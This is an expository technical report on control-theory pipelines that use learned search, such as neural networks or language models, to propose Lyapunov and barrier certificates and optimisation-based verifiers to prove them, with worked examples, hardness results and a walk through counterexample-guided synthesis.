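# Learning Candidates and Certifying Them: Pipelines That Pair Learned Search with Optimisation-Based Verification

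## What a certificate is, and the two stages of the pipeline

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that proves something about the system's future. If the function satisfies a few inequalities at every state in a region, the system must settle at its target or stay out of a forbidden zone. Engineers can establish this without computing the system's path. They want such proofs for drones, walking robots and vehicles because a simulation covers only the starting states someone chose.

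There is no general method for finding a certificate for a nonlinear system, and for a long time the search took a good deal of intuition and luck. Since about 2018, a growing body of work has split the task into two stages. First, a learning method, often a neural network trained by gradient descent, proposes a certificate and, in many cases, the controller too. Then a verifier built on optimisation or logic tries to prove that the inequalities hold for every state, or to find a state where they fail.

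### Systems, controllers and the properties at stake

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what happens next. For a pendulum, it is the angle and angular velocity. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes. In continuous time, this rule is a differential equation, x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of x and u is the control input, such as a motor torque. In discrete time, it is a one-step map, x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)).

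A controller π maps the state to an input, u = π(x). Substituting this into the dynamics gives the closed loop, which is x' = g(x) with g(x) = f(x, π(x)) in continuous time, or x(k+1) = G(x(k)) with G(x) = F(x, π(x)) in discrete time. The proofs below are about the closed loop, so they no longer apply if the controller changes.

An equilibrium is a state x at which the closed loop stays put, meaning g(x) = 0 or G(x) = x. By convention, we shift the coordinates to put it at the origin. The equilibrium is stable if we can keep trajectories as close to it as we like by starting them close enough, and asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it, though papers often use the term for any certified part of that set. An invariant set is one that trajectories never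 leave once inside.

With no input, any nonzero state of the one-dimensional system x' = x + u grows exponentially. The controller u = −2x turns the closed loop into x' = −x, whose solution x(t) = x(0)e^(−t) converges to zero from any starting point. The region of attraction is therefore the whole line, and every interval [−r, r] is invariant. Both properties follow from the solution formula here, but most nonlinear systems have no such formula. A certificate is a way to prove these properties without one.

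### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. It has to satisfy, on a region around the origin:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- in continuous time, ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0 at every state except the origin;
- in discrete time, V(G(x)) − V(x) < 0 at every state except the origin.

The product ∇V(x)·g(x), known as the Lie derivative, is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. Computing it requires only the formulas for V and g, not a trajectory. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest.

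V = x² works for the system x' = −x because its rate of change is 2x·(−x) = −2x². The same V works for the discrete-time system x(k+1) = x(k)/2, where it changes by x²/4 − x² = −3x²/4 at each step.

The inequalities imply convergence if the dynamics are continuous and, for some threshold c > 0, the sublevel set of V (all states with V(x) ≤ c) is closed, bounded and wholly inside the region where the inequalities hold. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c and V only falls, so the set is invariant. Since V keeps falling along the trajectory but never drops below zero, it approaches some limit ℓ ≥ 0. If ℓ were positive, the trajectory would stay where ℓ ≤ V ≤ c, a closed and bounded set that excludes the origin. The rate of decrease has a smallest value γ > 0 on that set, so V would lose at least γ per unit of time (or per step) and eventually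 become negative, which is impossible. Hence ℓ = 0, and the state converges to the origin, the only point of the sublevel set where V is zero. Repeating the invariance argument with smaller and smaller c also proves stability.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives a discrete-time proof along these lines. It also treats the global case, in which V grows without limit in every direction, so all its sublevel sets are bounded and the region of attraction is the whole space. In discrete time, a single step can jump between disconnected pieces of a sublevel set, so every piece must lie in the region where the inequalities hold. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a region-of-attraction theorem that includes this requirement.

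The argument certifies the sublevel set, which is usually smaller than the region on which the verifier checked the inequalities. Consider a planar system that spirals slowly inward, x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂, with V = x₁² + x₂². The rate of change of V is −0.2V, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Suppose the verifier has confirmed this only on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A trajectory from (0.9, 0.9) leaves the square almost at once and enters a region the verifier has not checked. The disc V ≤ 1 fits inside the square, so the argument certifies that disc but not the whole square.

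### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety: no trajectory from a set of initial states ever reaches a set of unsafe states. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, developed the method for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. For a purely continuous system their simpler set of conditions on a function B reads:

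- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- ∇B(x)·g(x) ≤ 0 at every state of the domain.

Along any trajectory, B starts at or below zero and cannot increase, so it never becomes positive. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, the trajectory never reaches one. This argument covers a trajectory only while it stays in the domain. In discrete time, the last condition becomes "if B(x) ≤ 0 then B(G(x)) ≤ 0", and the result follows by induction on the number of steps. Some authors, including Cao and colleagues, flip the sign and put the safe states where B ≥ 0.

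Suppose the system x' = −x starts with |x| ≤ 1 and must avoid |x| ≥ 2. Then B = x² − 2 is a barrier function, because it is at most −1 on the initial states and at least 2 on the unsafe ones, and its rate of change, −2x², is never positive. This B is the earlier Lyapunov function minus a constant, and Dawson and colleagues point out that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barrier functions in this way. The reverse does not hold, because a system can be safe without converging, as when a vehicle circles a track forever.

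Forbidding B to increase anywhere is more than safety needs, since only the border B = 0 matters. The "strict barrier certificate" in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) therefore only has to satisfy ∇B·g < 0 wherever B = 0. If a trajectory crossed into B > 0, there would be a last moment with B = 0 before it did, and the condition would make B negative just after that moment, which is a contradiction. The inequality has to be strict. Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a version that requires only ≤ on the border, and that version is false as stated. For x' = 1 and B = x³, the rate of change of B at x = 0 is 3x² = 0, so the condition holds, but every trajectory that starts at x < 0 passes through zero into the region where B is positive. A verifier that correctly checked the ≤ condition would therefore accept this B, even though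 it doesn't prove safety.

### "There exists" and "for all"

Stability and safety proofs of this kind share one logical form. Gao, in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, writes it as

∃V ∃π ∀x Φ(V, π, x)

that is, there exist a certificate V and a controller π such that for all states x the required inequalities Φ hold. Gao assigns learning to "there exists" and certification to "for all". The two quantifiers call for different tools, and the whole pipeline rests on that.

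Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, put the same thing as a nested optimisation. Choose V and π to minimise the worst value, over all states x, of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·g(x)) + V(0)²

Each term measures how badly one Lyapunov condition fails. The learner does the outer minimisation, using an average over sampled states. The inner maximisation searches every state in the domain, and Chang and colleagues use a solver for it. Even a score of zero would not show that the conditions hold, because the useless function V = 0 also scores zero, so the solver has to check the strict inequalities directly.

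For many systems, we know in advance that a certificate exists. Bof and colleagues prove a converse theorem for discrete time: if the trajectories near an equilibrium shrink exponentially, then a Lyapunov function exists. Their proof constructs the function by summing the state's squared distances from the origin over the next N steps. This construction is little help in practice because it requires the trajectories that the certificate was meant to replace.

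Control Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions are a variant with the quantifiers in a different order. They prove that a suitable input exists for every state, and the system finds that input by solving a small optimisation problem as it operates.

### One pass through the pipeline

The pipeline starts from a specification of the dynamics, the domain, any limits on the input, and the property to prove. For example, the dynamics might be x' = x³ + u, and the task might be to find a controller whose region of attraction contains the interval from −1.5 to 1.5.

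The learner proposes a candidate, perhaps V = x² with the controller u = −x. The closed loop is then x' = −x + x³, and V changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²).

Before attempting a proof, the pipeline tries falsification, a search that uses little computation to look for a state that violates the inequalities. It evaluates them at sampled states and often follows the gradient towards larger violations. At x = 1.2, the rate is about +1.27 when it should be negative, so the pipeline rejects the candidate and adds 1.2 to the learner's data as a counterexample. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses this kind of gradient search throughout training instead of solvers that need far more computation.

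A search can fail to find a violation even when one exists. Suppose the next controller is u = −2.24x. The inequality now fails only where |x| exceeds about 1.4967, roughly 0.2% of the interval, and a hundred random samples would miss that region four times out of five. A gradient search from x = 1.2 would find it, but such a search can't be relied on in ten dimensions with a neural network for V.

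A candidate that survives falsification goes to the verifier, which checks whether the region contains any state other than the origin where V ≤ 0 or V fails to decrease. This check has three possible outcomes.

"Proved" means that no such state exists. With u = −4x, the rate of change is −2x²(4 − x²). This is negative everywhere on the interval except at the origin, because 4 − x² is at least 1.75 there. The interval is exactly the sublevel set V ≤ 2.25, so it belongs to the region of attraction, which completes the task.

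When the verifier refutes a candidate, it returns a counterexample, which is added to the learner's data, and the loop starts again. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) traces this pattern, called counterexample-guided synthesis, to work on generating computer programs automatically.

A result is undecided when the verifier runs out of time or when its bounds or numerical tolerance are too coarse. The candidate may well be valid, so one can give the verifier more time, try a different verifier, or have the learner propose a candidate that is easier to check. If the loop never produces a proof, we can't conclude anything about the system, which may still be stable.

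Papers use the word "falsifier" differently. *PolarNet* (2026) notes that several methods for learning a controller together with its Lyapunov function pair a learner with a "falsifier", which searches for counterexamples, while others don't use one. Chang and colleagues use the word for a solver that can prove there are no counterexamples, which this report calls a verifier.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false candidate, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case in its class. Soundness alone is not enough, because a program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound. Completeness can depend on details of the problem, such as whether its domain is bounded. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) analyses a sum-of-squares test, which proves a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The test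 can be both sound and complete on bounded domains, but it is not complete on unbounded ones. The paper gives a one-dimensional system with a valid barrier certificate that the test misses.

Cao and colleagues distinguish two layers of soundness: the inequalities must imply the property, and the candidate must satisfy the inequalities. The verifier checks only the second, so even a sound verifier does not guarantee the property. In the case of B = x³, the inequalities do not imply the property.

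### A short history

Lyapunov's method is more than a century old, and for most of that time people built V by hand, usually from the physical energy of the system. The exception was stable linear systems, which always have a quadratic Lyapunov function that can be found by solving a matrix equation. From about 2000, sum-of-squares programming automated the search for polynomial dynamics, though it scales poorly with dimension, and in 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie used it to compute barrier certificates. Simulation-guided synthesis, which Dawson and colleagues count among the early approaches, already followed the outline of today's loop. It fits the coefficients of a fixed set of basis functions at sampled states by linear programming, passes the result to a logic solver, and refits whenever the solver returns a counterexample. Later methods used neural networks as candidates. In *The Lyapunov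 Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained a network as the Lyapunov function of a simulated inverted pendulum, with a structure that makes V positive away from the origin whatever the weights. Chang and colleagues then trained V and the controller together against a solver, using networks without that structure. In the 2026 system of Cao and colleagues, the learner is a language model that writes V as a formula.

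## Why learning does the searching and optimisation the checking

None of the learners described so far guarantees that its candidates are valid, but they don't have to if the verifier is sound. When the verifier rejects a false candidate, the loop runs another round, which only takes more computing time. If the verifier accepts a false certificate, no later stage of the pipeline would catch the error, and engineers may fly a drone relying on a wrong proof. The verifier therefore has to be rigorous, while the learner can use any heuristic that is right often enough to be worth running.

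Abate concedes that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier looks unintuitive, but reports that it works for Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and more complex proofs. Engineers also only have to trust the verifier, because a candidate that passes its check has the same guarantee whether it came from the original learner, a newer one or a guess.

This asymmetry makes an unreliable learner acceptable. A learner is worth using because the search is often much harder than the check.

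### Unknowns that multiply each other

Optimisation is most dependable on convex problems, where the average of any two admissible solutions is also admissible. The search for a Lyapunov function V is convex if the closed loop is fixed and V is a weighted sum of fixed terms. Every inequality is then linear in the weights, so if two such functions decrease along the trajectories, their average does too.

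This breaks down once the controller is also unknown, because the rate of change of V, written V' from here on, then contains products of V's coefficients and the controller's. For the system x₁' = −x₁ + u₁, x₂' = −x₂ + u₂, the controller u₁ = 4x₂, u₂ = 0 is stabilising, and V = x₁² + 5x₂² proves it. By symmetry, u₁ = 0, u₂ = 4x₁ is also stabilising, with V = 5x₁² + x₂². The average of the two is u₁ = 2x₂, u₂ = 2x₁. With this average controller, any state with x₁ = x₂ ≠ 0 grows exponentially, so no V can certify it.

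A second product of unknowns appears when V only has to decrease on its own sublevel set V ≤ c. The usual method is to look for a function s(x) ≥ 0, called a multiplier, such that −V' ≥ s·(c − V) at every state. Wherever V ≤ c, the right-hand side is at least zero, so V cannot increase there. For x' = −x + x³ and V = x², the multiplier s = 2x² works for every c up to 1. When V is also unknown, the condition contains the product s·V.

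Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial system has a stabilising control law. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Although that search is convex, each inequality has to hold for all x, and testing that can itself be hard.

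Gradient descent copes with the products by adjusting V and the controller together. It may get stuck at a poor candidate, in which case one can restart it from somewhere else. When it stops, V and the controller are fixed and there is nothing left to choose. For the first controller above, what remains to check is that

−V' = 2(x₁ − 2x₂)² + 2x₂²

is positive away from the origin, which is a statement about x₁ and x₂ alone.

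### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

The form of V can be a bigger obstacle than its coefficients. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo published a very simple example,

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, since y decays to zero and x then follows x' ≈ −x. Yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system on the whole plane.

The proof, as Ahmadi (2012) gives it in the doctoral thesis *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*, compares two points on one trajectory. Start at (k, αk) with k > 1 and α > 0. The system has an explicit solution, which reaches the height y = α at time ln k, and by then x has grown to e^(α(k−1)). For α = 1 and k = 10, the system travels from (10, 10) to about (8103, 1). A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the second point than at the first:

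V(e^(α(k−1)), α) < V(k, αk).

If V is a polynomial, the right-hand side grows at most like a power of k, while the left-hand side grows exponentially unless V does not depend on x at that height. This exception is possible for only finitely many α, so for any other α the inequality fails when k is large enough.

A logarithm grows slowly enough to compensate. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² falls from about 104.6 to about 19 between the two points in the example. To show that it falls everywhere, multiply −V' by the positive quantity 1 + x²:

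−V'·(1 + x²) = x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, and its first two terms are already positive everywhere except at the origin. Anyone can check this by expanding the brackets.

The hard step was to look beyond polynomials and try a logarithm. For V = a·ln(1 + x²) + b·y², the expression −V'·(1 + x²) is linear in a and b, and the Lyapunov conditions hold exactly when a > 0 and b ≥ a/4. These inequalities define a convex set, so an optimiser could easily find suitable coefficients.

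The example does depend on requiring a proof over the whole plane. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) notes that a quadratic function works near the origin. The function x² + y² decreases wherever y < 1, so it certifies any disc of radius below 1. Ahmadi's thesis also cites Peet's theorem that a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions if its trajectories near the equilibrium shrink exponentially. Most pipelines work on a bounded box, so a polynomial Lyapunov function will often exist, though its degree may be very high.

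Some systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the equilibrium. Ahmadi and El Khadir gave one of degree seven. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found one among homogeneous systems, whose right-hand sides contain only terms of a single degree. Ahmadi (2011), in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, had conjectured that a stable system of this kind always has a polynomial Lyapunov function, while proving that the necessary degree can be arbitrarily large even for cubic systems in the plane. The counterexample is a cubic system in the plane too. In polar coordinates it reads

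r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin, moving outward in some directions and inward in others, and each full turn shrinks the radius by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. A Lyapunov function has to decrease even where the state moves outward. Liu and Fitzsimmons use H = r²·e^(−5 sin 2θ), and a few lines of calculus confirm that its rate of change is −2r²H. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro discovered the counterexample and drafted the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checked a formal version of the main result, so the discovery was itself split between learned search and separate verification.

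### A search with no stopping rule

Every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials, with a numerator of degree 2r + 2 for some whole number r. For each fixed r, a classical algorithm by Tarski can decide whether a suitable numerator exists. One can therefore search through r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, running this check each time, and the search will eventually end with a proof of stability if the system is stable.

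If the system is not stable, the procedure runs forever, and there is no general way to know when to stop. In *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) prove that no algorithm can tell the stable systems from the others, for any odd degree from three upwards and any sufficiently large dimension. Therefore no formula can predict how large r has to be, since one could otherwise stop at the predicted value and declare the system unstable. A learner may find a certificate much sooner than this enumeration does, but it cannot provide a stopping rule either.

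Korda (2026) shows in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that stability without convergence is also undecidable, even with only five state variables. This settles a conjecture of Vladimir Arnold, who asked in 1976 whether an algorithm exists. Shevchenko and colleagues point out that, for this weaker property, there is no known type of certificate that enumeration is guaranteed to find.

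These are worst-case theorems, so they imply little about a drone or a pendulum. The dimension in the theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues is very large, and they did not compute it. Korda shows that homogeneous systems with two state variables are decidable. But the theorems do rule out a general-purpose synthesiser that always returns either a certificate or a proof that the system is unstable.

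### Why passing at many samples is not a proof

A verifier is still needed after training, even though the learner has already evaluated the inequalities at thousands of states. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, train a network that generates robot motions together with a Lyapunov network and a barrier network. They point out that a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the inequalities hold between the sampled states. With their loss, it doesn't even guarantee that they hold at the sampled states, because states that satisfy an inequality by a wide margin can offset states that violate it.

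Samples can prove that a function is never negative only if we also know how fast it can change between them. Let h(x) be the quantity that must not be negative, for instance −V'(x), and suppose its Lipschitz constant is 10 in the maximum norm, so that h changes by at most 10d if no coordinate moves by more than d. If h is at least 0.1 at a sampled state, it cannot drop below zero while every coordinate stays within 0.01 of its sampled value. Each sample therefore covers a box with sides of 0.02, and covering an interval of length 2 takes 100 samples.

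| State variables | Samples for a box of side 2 | Time at a million samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | about 12 days |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |

This calculation makes the method look better than it is. V' is zero at the equilibrium, so no fixed margin is available nearby, and that region needs a separate argument. The method also needs a proven Lipschitz constant, because an estimate from samples would bring back the original gap.

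Binny and colleagues consider such dense grids too computationally demanding and settle for a statistical guarantee. They draw a fresh set of random states, compute the worst violation at each, and use conformal prediction to bound the probability that another random state violates the conditions. Unlike the number of grid points, the number of samples needed for such a bound does not grow with dimension. For example, if 3,000 independently drawn states all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that a new state drawn in the same way has at most a 0.1% chance of failing.

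That may be useful, but Lyapunov's argument holds only if the inequality is satisfied at every state along a trajectory, and a trajectory can enter the remaining 0.1%. In the earlier example with u = −2.24x, the violations filled only about 0.2% of the interval, but they were exactly the states from which the system runs away.

An optimisation-based verifier does better than a grid because it works with the formula for h, not just its values. In the logarithm example, the sum of squares covers every state in the plane with one line of algebra, which no number of samples could do.

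### When convex optimisation does both jobs

Some systems don't need a separate learner and verifier. For a linear closed loop x' = Ax, where x is a vector and A a matrix, a candidate Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P. The Lyapunov conditions are that P is positive definite and AᵀP + PA is negative definite. If the system is asymptotically stable, the equation AᵀP + PA = −I has exactly one solution P, and it meets both conditions. Otherwise, no P meets them. Solving this one equation therefore either finds a certificate or shows that the system isn't asymptotically stable.

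One can even design a linear controller u = Kx in the same step. The dynamics x' = Ax + Bu lead to an inequality that contains the product of P and K, but a classical change of variables removes it. With Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, the decrease condition says that

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ

is negative definite, which is linear in both unknowns. In the example with two controllers, averaging Q and Y instead of V and the controller gives u₁ = ⅔x₂, u₂ = ⅔x₁, and this closed loop is stable. So the obstacle there came from the choice of variables. For general nonlinear systems no such substitution is known.

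For polynomial systems with a fixed controller, sum-of-squares programming searches all polynomials V up to a chosen degree and returns V along with the algebraic proof. A failed search can also be informative. Ahmadi's thesis gives a homogeneous system of degree seven in two variables for which the search finds nothing at degrees 2, 4 and 6. A homogeneous polynomial in two variables is non-negative exactly when it is a sum of squares, so this failure proves that no polynomial Lyapunov function of those degrees exists. The solver finds one at degree 8. When a loop of learner and verifier fails to find a Lyapunov function, the failure provides no comparable proof.

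In other cases, the one-step search misses a function that works. For another system in the thesis, V = ½(x₁² + x₂²) never increases, and its derivative V' is zero only at the origin and at three other states that the system leaves at once. A standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem then proves stability. But −V' is a shifted copy of the Motzkin polynomial, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares. The quadratic search therefore fails, and the solver finds a different function only at degree 4.

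Raising the degree is often enough. The thesis proves that if a homogeneous system has a polynomial Lyapunov function, it also has one that a sum-of-squares search can find. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) proves that every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has a rational Lyapunov function that can be found by semidefinite programming, the convex method behind sum-of-squares programming. This includes the system of Liu and Fitzsimmons, for which the paper gives an explicit rational Lyapunov function. A search restricted to polynomials would have failed on that system at every degree, but a convex search among ratios of polynomials would have succeeded without a learner.

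The objections to the one-step approach are mostly practical. Dawson and colleagues criticise it for scaling poorly, a problem that gets worse as the polynomial degree rises, and Binny and colleagues warn that high degrees lead to rounding errors and badly conditioned problems. A neural-network controller with the usual activation functions also makes the closed loop non-polynomial, so sum-of-squares programming no longer applies directly.

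### When the check is the harder half

The argument for a separate verifier assumes that checking a fixed candidate is manageable, and sometimes it isn't. Even the simplest Lyapunov condition, V(x) > 0 away from the origin, is NP-hard to check for polynomials of degree four. Ahmadi's thesis proves this by turning a logic puzzle into a polynomial. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that make exactly one entry true in each of several clauses, such as "x₁, not x₂, x₄". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and add up two kinds of terms:

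- xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² for each variable, which is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1;
- a square for each clause, here (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₄ − 1)², which is zero only when the entries add up to one.

The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. A test for strict positivity would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. This type of puzzle is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but its solutions are quick to check. One extra variable turns the sum into a homogeneous polynomial V. The system in the thesis, x' = −∇V(x), is asymptotically stable exactly when V is positive away from the origin, so deciding stability is NP-hard for cubic systems too.

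Neural networks are also hard to verify. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function on the corresponding part of the domain, and we can use a linear program to search for a violation there. But a network with 60 units has up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, patterns of active units. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region drives a ReLU network's output into a forbidden range. Confirming a counterexample takes a single evaluation of the network, but no known method can always prove quickly that there are none.

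These results concern the worst case, which a learner need not produce. If a system has one Lyapunov function, it has infinitely many, and some are far easier to verify than others. Training can favour the easier ones by using a smaller network, a larger margin or a more convenient formula. Training only for good behaviour in simulation may produce a controller that works well but that no available verifier can certify.

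### Which approach fits which problem

Convex optimisation is a sensible first choice for linear systems, and for polynomial systems with a few state variables and a given controller. It needs no training data, and a failure rules out the class of certificates searched. Learning is worthwhile when the dynamics are not polynomial, when the controller is itself a network, or when the certificate lies outside any class that a convex program can search. The verifier must still be able to check the candidate, which in practice limits the number of state variables and the size of the networks. Beyond that limit, a statistical bound may be the best available result, and engineers should report it as a bound on the probability of a violation, not as a proof of stability.

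The two approaches also combine well. In the example of Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo, a learner would only have to suggest the terms ln(1 + x²) and y². A convex program could then choose the weights and prove the inequalities in a single step.

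## How candidates are found: training on samples and counterexamples

A neural learner adjusts the candidate until the required inequalities hold at a finite list of states, and a verifier then checks the rest of the domain. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from choosing those states better.

### The training loss

The learner minimises a loss, a single number that measures how badly the candidate violates the inequalities at the sampled states x₁, …, x_N. Chang and colleagues, who presented their method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, average the violations from their nested optimisation over these states:

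(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V'(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The controller enters this loss through V'.

Take the damped oscillator x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂ and the template V = x₁² + a·x₁x₂ + x₂², which leaves only the number a to train. Along trajectories,

V' = −a·x₁² − a·x₁x₂ − (2 − a)·x₂².

Suppose the samples are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −3), and training starts from a = 1.9. The only violation is at (1, −3), where V' = 11a − 18 = 2.9. With a step size of 0.02, each gradient step lowers a by about 0.073. After four steps a is about 1.607, the loss is zero, and training stops. The candidate is still invalid, because V' is about +0.03 at (1, −2), a point outside the samples.

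Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, change the loss so that training does not stop when the inequalities only just hold. They require a margin, V ≥ ε and V' ≤ −ε, and replace the max with a "leaky" version, so further improvement still lowers the loss slightly after the inequality holds. The margin also rules out the useless function V = 0. It cannot be met very close to the equilibrium, where V and V' both go to zero, so samples there always add a little to the loss.

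Barrier certificates need a loss with three terms, one each for the initial states, the unsafe states and the border B = 0. A random sample almost never lies exactly on the border, so Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, use a belt of states where B is close to zero. At first they penalised samples in the belt where B was increasing, but training often reshaped B until the belt contained no samples, which removed the penalty without improving B. They now reward the samples in the belt where B decreases and leave the others unpenalised, so emptying the belt no longer lowers the loss.

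The controller's training signal through V' can be too weak. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, add to the loss the average cosine of the angle between the state and its velocity, which is lowest when the system heads straight for the origin. This term can only encourage such motion, not require it, because many stable systems cannot move that way. For example, at (1, 0) the oscillator's velocity is (0, −1), at right angles to the direction of the origin, and a motor acting on x₂ could not turn it towards the origin.

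### Keeping the region from shrinking to nothing

Chang and colleagues require V to decrease on a whole box of states, then look for the largest sublevel set inside the box. The stability argument only needs V to decrease inside that sublevel set. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that requiring a decrease on the whole box can make training fail. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, a search could always find a state in the box that violated this requirement.

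Their own loss counts a violation only where V is below a threshold ρ. At each sampled state, it takes the smaller of ρ − V and the amount by which the decrease condition fails. Outside the sublevel set, ρ − V is negative, so the state adds nothing to the loss. Because the system runs in discrete time, the second quantity also includes a penalty for jumping out of the box.

This creates a new way to reach zero loss, by making the sublevel set tiny. For example, the system x' = −x + x³ has the interval from −1 to 1 as its region of attraction. With V = w·x² and ρ = 1, the sublevel set is |x| < 1/√w. The loss is zero for every w ≥ 1, including w = 1,000,000, where the set is only |x| < 0.001.

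Yang and colleagues therefore choose some candidate states cᵢ that they want the region to contain, and add the term

Σ max(0, V(cᵢ)/ρ − 1),

which is positive whenever one of these states lies outside. In the example, a candidate state at 0.9 contributes max(0, 0.81w − 1), so w must also be at most about 1.23, and the sublevel set then reaches at least to 0.9. A candidate state at 1.1 would bring the two terms into conflict, because no trajectory from there converges. Only a change of controller could satisfy both. Chang and colleagues use a different term for the same purpose, which compares V with the distance from the origin and so controls how steeply V rises.

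### Why random samples run out

A good training set contains states on both sides of the region's edge. Training only on samples outside the region shrinks it towards the origin, and if all the samples are inside, they give no information about where it could grow. In two dimensions, uniform sampling from a well-chosen box provides both kinds.

In higher dimensions, nearly every sample lands outside the region of attraction. A ball that touches all the sides of a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. If the ball is only half as wide as the box, its share drops to 20%, 0.13% and about one part in 12.6 million. The effect is already strong for the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cart-pole's final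 region of attraction fills less than 1% of the training box.

Taking more samples requires more computation and is often unnecessary. Peruffo and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that samples the domain uniformly and verifies once at the end. The earlier method used about 65,000 samples on three benchmarks and 2.1 million on a fourth, while theirs started from 500 or 1,000. On the fourth, a three-dimensional obstacle-avoidance problem, learning took 20 seconds instead of 53 minutes. They attribute the improvement to the small starting set together with the counterexamples added later. But on two of the four benchmarks, including this one, the first candidate passed verification before any counterexamples were added, so the small starting set was enough by itself.

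### The loop, step by step

Counterexample-guided synthesis lets the verifier choose the additional samples. Edwards and colleagues describe a typical version, which they built into Fossil, a software tool for producing certificates:

1. The learner draws some initial states at random and trains the candidate on them.
2. A translator freezes the network's weights and writes the candidate and its rate of change as formulas. It also rounds the coefficients, since very small ones slow the solver down. The rounding happens before the check, so it cannot invalidate the proof.
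3. The verifier looks for a state that breaks the rules. For a Lyapunov function, this is a state x ≠ 0 in the domain with V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the loop ends with a certificate.
5. Otherwise, the state it found joins the samples, and training resumes.

Here is the loop for the oscillator and the template with one unknown a:

| Round | Proposal | Rate of change V' | Counterexample | Consequence |
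|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 0 | −2x₂² | (1, 0), where V' = 0 | a must be above 0 |
| 2 | a = 1.9 | −1.9x₁² − 1.9x₁x₂ − 0.1x₂² | (1, −2), where V' = 1.5 | a must be below 1.6 |
| 3 | a = 0.8 | −0.8x₁² − 0.8x₁x₂ − 1.2x₂² | none | V is a Lyapunov function |

The consequences come from putting the counterexample into the general formula. At (1, 0), V' = −a, which is negative only if a > 0. At (1, −2), V' = 5a − 8, which is negative only if a < 1.6. The third proposal is the midpoint of what remains. To verify it, complete the square:

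−V' = 0.8(x₁ + x₂/2)² + x₂².

This is positive everywhere except at the origin, and so is V = (x₁ + 0.4x₂)² + 0.84x₂².

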